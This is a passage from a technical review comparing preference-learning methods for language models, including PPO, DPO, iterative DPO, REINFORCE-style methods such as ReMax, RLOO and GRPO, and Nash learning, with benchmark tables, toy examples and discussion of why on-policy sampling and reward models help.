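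| Training | Dialogue | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

Basic PPO made the model much worse at APPS than it was after SFT, so someone who tried only that version could reasonably have concluded that PPO doesn't work. Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, but normalization produced a larger gain at every level of APPS. This may be partly because normalization was added first and repaired a run that had gone wrong. The table doesn't show the effect of each change alone.

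On dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012. Basic PPO already scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO, so poor tuning doesn't explain why PPO had looked weak on that kind of task. PPO also trained for more passes through the data than DPO did, five to two on dialogue and 16 to one on programming. Xu and colleagues stopped DPO after one pass on programming because it was already damaging the model.

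### Dialogue and code

The dialogue test used HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 comparisons. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. PPO beat DPO on 42 prompts, lost on 30 and tied on 28. Against iterative DPO it won on 36, lost on 28 and tied on 36. If PPO and DPO were equally good, a gap as large as 42 to 30 would turn up by chance about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45 to 29 against DPO and by 38 to 33 against iterative DPO, but they agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time. PPO was probably better than plain DPO here, but its lead over iterative DPO is much less certain.

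A test of different β values raises a question about the theory. With β at 0, PPO has no KL penalty, yet it scored 0.705 on dialogue, while DPO's best score at any β was 0.611. If the penalty were PPO's main protection against bad responses outside the data, removing it should have lowered its score by more than 0.013.

The largest differences were on code. For CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, which were checked on public tests, and ten were submitted for the hidden tests. With a 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. The previous best result in the comparison was 16.4%, from DeepMind's AlphaCode.

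After one pass of training on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model wrote meaningless code. Of the experiments on real tasks, this one most resembles the three-response example. Training may have lowered the probability of both programs in each pair and raised the probability of other text. But a badly chosen learning rate could cause a similar collapse, and Xu and colleagues report only one learning rate for DPO.

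On APPS, PPO's advantage depended on the size of the model. These are the percentages of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

SFT slightly beat PPO at 7 billion parameters, including on the interview and competition problems. Iterative DPO never improved on SFT.

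In the code experiments, PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, and the same tests supplied the labels for iterative DPO, so none of the code results involve human preferences. They are good evidence that PPO can use a reliable reward, but much weaker evidence about which method learns better from people's noisy comparisons, where PPO has to rely on a reward model that may be wrong.

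### Later comparisons

Ivison and colleagues made a more even comparison in June 2024. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on the same five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but its mean advantage was only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to work through math problems step by step, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

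The choice of data made a bigger difference. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with the worst of the five training datasets to 61.0 with the best, so a team with a weak dataset would have gained more by replacing it than by switching from DPO to PPO.

In some recent tests, neither method wins consistently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores across eight kinds of task. PPO led DPO by 4.94 to 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but DPO led by 6.45 to 6.23 on Llama-3.2-3B. The starting models scored 4.84 and 6.33, so neither method changed them much and the test was unlikely to show which is better.

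### When a reward model helps

Xu and colleagues blamed DPO's problems on gaps in the preference data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can go wrong even when the reference model covers every response and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't adjust the probability of each response separately.

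In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, which sets their probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. θ starts at 0, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β at 2, for instance, θ settles near 0.5, which lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best, from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2 to about 1.88. A separate reward model can learn from the few remaining comparisons that the second response is best, and RLHF then lowers θ.

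Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when each method should do better. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal policy. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. They found the same pattern in small experiments with GPT-2 Large, using an online form of DPO that trains on fresh responses. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model.

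Shi and colleagues also argue that a reward is often easier to learn from limited data. Suppose a response has d features and only k of them affect its reward. In a simplified task with two-token responses, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. DPO's task is harder because the policy must account at each token for how the reference model would be likely to continue. They cite the results of Xu and colleagues as support for RLHF's advantage with a perfect reward. This fits the code tasks but not the safety tests, which used a learned reward model.

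The argument by Yang and colleagues is less persuasive as a case for PPO. They claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy makes the preferred response in each pair the more likely one, which can fail when the reference model strongly favors the worse response. But they acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy then favors the worse response too. As with the 60–40 vote discussed under KTO, this looks like a weakness of the objective that both methods share.

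Swamy and colleagues tested the data-coverage explanation by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. One version used the original human comparisons, and the other used new responses ranked by a reward model. Both used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates, which removed most of the differences that complicate a comparison of DPO with PPO. The version with new responses still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. Both versions had the same form of regularization, so a failure to stay near the reference model can't fully explain the gap.

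Their explanation, which is close to that of Shi and colleagues, is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model has less to learn. They predicted that the gap would shrink when judging was no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the extra round of training on new responses added only about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. A model can't judge that overlap without in effect knowing that summary.

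### Iterative DPO after 2024

The failure of iterative DPO on tasks with a checkable answer is the 2024 result that has held up least well. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems and checked the final answers with a program. For instruction-following, a reward model supplied the scores and GPT-4 judged the results.

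| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO on responses collected beforehand | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new responses from a copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new responses from the current policy | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

DPO with fresh responses matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing the copy only every 100 updates still gave 58.9% on Math500. These results don't directly contradict those of Xu and colleagues, because the tasks differ from APPS and CodeContests and the starting model was newer and already tuned to follow instructions. But they show that DPO's loss can work well with rewards from an automatic checker.

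When none of the sampled programs for an APPS problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which brought back text that the policy hadn't written. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems with no correct samples, a difference that may matter. They still found that DPO training often became unstable, and on mathematics the length of the responses could collapse if the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference model along with the policy reduced that risk, much as a moving reference model had helped PPO in 2024.

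## What sampling from the current model adds

DPO and PPO differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated methods by whether they train on-policy, meaning on responses the current policy has just generated, and whether they make several updates on each of those responses. They also considered whether a method has a negative gradient, a part of the update that directly lowers the probability of bad responses.

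| Method | On-policy | Reuses its samples | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO | no | – | yes |
| Imitating preferred responses | no | – | no |
| Best-of-N or RWR on a fixed dataset | no | – | no |
| Best-of-N or RWR on new samples | yes | yes | no |

REINFORCE is a much older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting the average reward of the batch. This subtraction makes responses that score below average less likely, an effect called the negative gradient. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses' log-ratios.

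The supervised methods only train the model to imitate responses. Best-of-N uses the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt, while reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses all of them and gives the higher-scoring ones more weight.

### A toy problem and a length test

The first experiments used a toy problem with a known reward, so errors in a reward model couldn't affect the result. A response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference model mostly produced tokens near number 15. The reward peaked at token 20 in one version of the problem and at token 70 in the other.

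Under the reference model, token 70 is about an eighth as likely as token 20. The ideal response has ten such tokens, so it is about a billion times rarer when the reward peaks at 70 than when it peaks at 20.

Tajwar and colleagues fixed the total number of samples and varied how often the policy generated new ones. Frequent small batches worked better than occasional large ones for both reward functions, but samples from earlier versions of the policy did much less harm when the reward peaked at 20.

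In another comparison, on a fixed dataset, IPO beat both best-of-N and RWR, again by less when good responses were already common. Best-of-N caught up with IPO when given an extra term that lowered the probability of the losing responses. Since this term was the only change, the result is good evidence that the negative gradient helps.

Next they trained language models to produce responses of a certain length, using a reward model learned from preference pairs. In the Min Length task, shorter was always better. In Mode Length, the best length was 203, the average in the dataset. Skew Length also rewarded short responses, but most responses in its dataset had been artificially shortened, so the dataset overlapped less with what the reference model would write.

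In the table, the toy reward is the one that peaks at token 70, and the other two columns give the average response length. Training times are in brackets.

| Training | Toy reward (higher is better) | Min Length (lower is better) | Skew Length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed data | 0.82 (1.7 h) | 1.0 (1.3 h) | 11.8 (0.12 h) |
| PPO | 0.92 (0.93 h) | 20.5 (4.84 h) | 15.8 (7.26 h) |
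| RWR on new samples | 0.88 (0.12 h) | 65.5 (15.5 h) | 15.8 (15.5 h) |
| DPO or IPO on new samples | 0.92 (0.12 h) | 1.0 (0.4 h) | 0.0 (0.4 h) |

The contrastive losses, DPO and IPO, did best or tied for best on every task when they trained on new samples. But on Min Length, DPO reached the same length with a fixed dataset, though it took longer. On both length tasks, DPO on fixed data also produced shorter responses on average than PPO, so new samples don't guarantee a better result than a good offline loss. The errors are large, at ±25.4 for PPO on Min Length and ±14.0 for offline DPO on Skew Length.

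On Mode Length, all the methods performed similarly, and it hardly mattered how recently the samples were drawn. The reference model already wrote responses of about the right length, so training had little to change.

Reusing samples for several updates affected PPO and Best-of-N differently. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because clipping removes the contribution of samples that no longer fit the policy. Best-of-N, which has no clipping, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more.

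### Tests on general instructions

A reward that is highest for an empty response is a poor measure of useful writing. For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from feedback, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Separate "gold" reward models scored the responses in place of human judges. On AlpacaFarm, REINFORCE and RWR earned higher rewards when they used samples from more recent versions of the model. On both datasets, DPO improved on the reference model more than imitating the preferred responses did. The paper gives these results only as graphs.

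The graphs also show that on AlpacaFarm, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, which its loss permits. On UltraFeedback, it made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and these responses are easier to tell apart. But the model trained on UltraFeedback was also larger, so its size could also explain the difference. Training a model only to imitate the preferred responses made the rejected ones more likely too.

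They tested DPO's loss on new samples only in the toy and length tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues' 2025 experiments are better evidence that this combination works on ordinary instructions.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results using the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π_opt), which averages over the policy's own responses. This divergence heavily penalizes the policy for producing responses that the optimal policy avoids, but only lightly for neglecting some of the good ones. It is therefore mode-seeking, meaning that the policy can concentrate on a few good responses early in training. Weighted imitation on a fixed dataset minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the target's responses. That divergence is mode-covering because it heavily penalizes the policy for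 neglecting any response that the target produces often.

Suppose A and B are equally good responses and C is a bad one. The table shows one step of gradient descent on each divergence, with a learning rate of 1 and a separate parameter for each response.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Current policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| After a mode-covering step | 40.8% | 16.6% | 42.6% |
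| After a mode-seeking step | 48.5% | 14.2% | 37.3% |

The mode-seeking step takes more probability away from C and gives most of it to A, the good response that the policy already favors. Both versions would reach the target with enough steps, but real training usually stops earlier, so reaching some good response faster can matter.

But the mode-seeking update is small for rare responses because it is multiplied by the response's current probability. If A starts at 39% and B at 1%, the mode-covering step raises B's parameter by 0.44, while the mode-seeking step raises it by only 0.05. Mode-seeking alone therefore can't explain why new samples help most when the best responses are rare.

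A more likely reason is that the policy can reach better responses gradually. In the length tasks, slightly shorter responses score slightly better, so each batch is a little shorter than the one before, while the responses in a fixed dataset don't change. However, if every response the policy can find scores the same, new samples don't indicate how to improve it.

The theory is also weaker for DPO than for reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a negative gradient widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the rejected response is suitably chosen, but they don't prove this for every dataset.

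### Why new samples help without new labels

The reward model in the length tasks learned from the same kind of preference pairs that DPO uses. Swamy and colleagues note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the policy can't create any. The improvement therefore needs an explanation other than added information.

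The proposed explanation for the summary results, that judging is easier to learn than writing, also fits the length tasks. A reward model can learn from the preference pairs that shorter responses are better, then apply that rule to lengths that rarely appear in the dataset. DPO's loss applies the rule directly only to the responses in the pairs, while training on new samples can apply it to other responses too.

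This works only if the rule still holds outside the data. Tajwar and colleagues didn't study the effect of reward-model quality, and length is about the easiest rule a reward model could learn.

### ReMax: sampling without a value network

On-policy training doesn't require all of PPO's components. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) remove the value network and go back to REINFORCE. They argue that PPO suits tasks such as video games, where the environment can be slow and unpredictable and rewards arrive along the way. In RLHF, by contrast, the model can generate a whole response quickly, each token simply extends the text, and the reward model gives one score at the end.

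Without a value network, the trainer needs another way to determine whether a reward is good for a given prompt. ReMax generates one response by ordinary random sampling and a second, "greedy" response by taking the most likely token at every step. It then subtracts the greedy response's reward from the sampled response's reward. If the sampled response scores 0.7 and the greedy one scores 0.5, the difference is +0.2 and the update makes every token of the sampled response more likely. If the sampled response scores only 0.3, the difference is −0.2 and the update makes its tokens less likely. Subtracting this baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction, because the greedy reward doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled.

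For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast. To fit on the same 80 GB GPUs, PPO had to move some of its data off them, which slows training and probably explains some of ReMax's speedup. ReMax also removes four settings that PPO users have to tune. A Mistral-7B model trained with ReMax won 94.78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, so that figure isn't comparable with the earlier AlpacaEval 2 results.

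The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same credit, including any that made the response worse. *Back to Basics* reports that this matters little in practice. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and base model. RLOO, a version that compares several responses to the same prompt, also beat DPO. But Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO handles reused samples better than REINFORCE does, which is an advantage when generating text takes a lot of compute.

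*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that ReMax, RLOO and GRPO differ mainly in their baselines. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

- **ReMax** subtracts the greedy answer's reward. If the greedy answer is wrong, the correct answer gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.
- **RLOO** subtracts the average reward of the other three answers. The correct answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3.
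- **GRPO** subtracts the average of all four, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. Its original version then divides these by the standard deviation of the four rewards.

Before that division, RLOO's weights are 4/3 times GRPO's. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem under either method.

### Nash learning: comparisons without a single score

ReMax keeps the reward model, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first.

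A preference model can represent preference patterns that no set of scores can. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which would put A about 2.08 above itself. A reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

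A group's preferences can be cyclic even if no individual's are. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one third of people prefer A to B, another third prefer B to C, and the rest prefer C to A. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs. When people compare A and B, the first group chooses A and the rest split evenly, so A wins 2/3 of the time.

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two players can do better by changing strategy alone. Here the solution is to produce each response one third of the time. Against that mixture, A ties with itself, beats B with probability 2/3 and beats C with probability 1/3, so its average win probability is 1/2, as it is for B and C. A policy that always produced A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

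Munos and colleagues add that a reward-based policy would change too much when the population changes slightly. If the group that prefers C to A shrinks to 32.3% and the others grow to 33.8% each, A gets the highest score and the reward-maximizing policy always produces A. The Nash solution barely changes, producing A and C 33.8% of the time each and B 32.3%.

However, this comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which developers use in practice and which makes the contrast much smaller. The scores of A and C differ by only about 0.02, so with β at 0.1 and a reference model that produces all three equally often, a model trained with RLHF would produce A about 37% of the time, B 33% and C 30%.

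The practical algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of that policy and the reference model. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response wins, minus 1/2, with a KL penalty. Nash-MD needs no value network.

They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons with a standard RLHF model, but versions with slightly different mixtures won between 50% and 56%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, since they didn't tune the methods extensively and the approaches relied on different learned models. A policy trained only against the fixed SFT model beat that model 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 14.8% of the time.

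*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same kind of solution and proves that a single policy can find it by playing against itself. The policy generates several responses, a person or model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

The experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, leaving language models to later work. When preferences among three options formed a cycle, self-play found the right mixture almost exactly, while a reward model usually led the policy to choose just one option. With noisy labels, self-play did noticeably worse than a reward model on some robot tasks, probably because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

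In one robot task, the preferences ran in a circle around a central point, so every position had a better one further round. During training, the robot's final position kept moving around the circle. Averaged over training, the policy covered all the positions, but no single version of it was the balanced mixture. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the final policy itself approaches the solution, although their proof covers a simplified setting with a separate probability for each response.

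*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applied self-play to language models, and *S-SPPO* (2026) builds on that method. How much these methods can improve on a reward model depends partly on how often real preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The summary experiment didn't measure how often this happens.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

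Recent reinforcement learning recipes still sample responses from the model being trained, though sometimes from a slightly older version of it, as for GLM-5, and they often drop the value network. According to Lambert, early attempts to reproduce ChatGPT's training used PPO, but later research showed the promise of simpler REINFORCE-style methods, which need less memory. DeepSeek introduced one of these methods, GRPO, in 2024 and used it to train R1, its 2025 reasoning model, largely with rewards that a program could check. DPO can still be used for the preference training that comes before reinforcement learning.

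The biggest change is the source of the reward. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, give particular attention to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Each check can provide information that no preference dataset contained, so new samples help more directly than they did in the 2024 experiments with learned reward models. Nash learning also loses its main advantage on these tasks, because a right-or-wrong reward is a single score and can't produce circular preferences.
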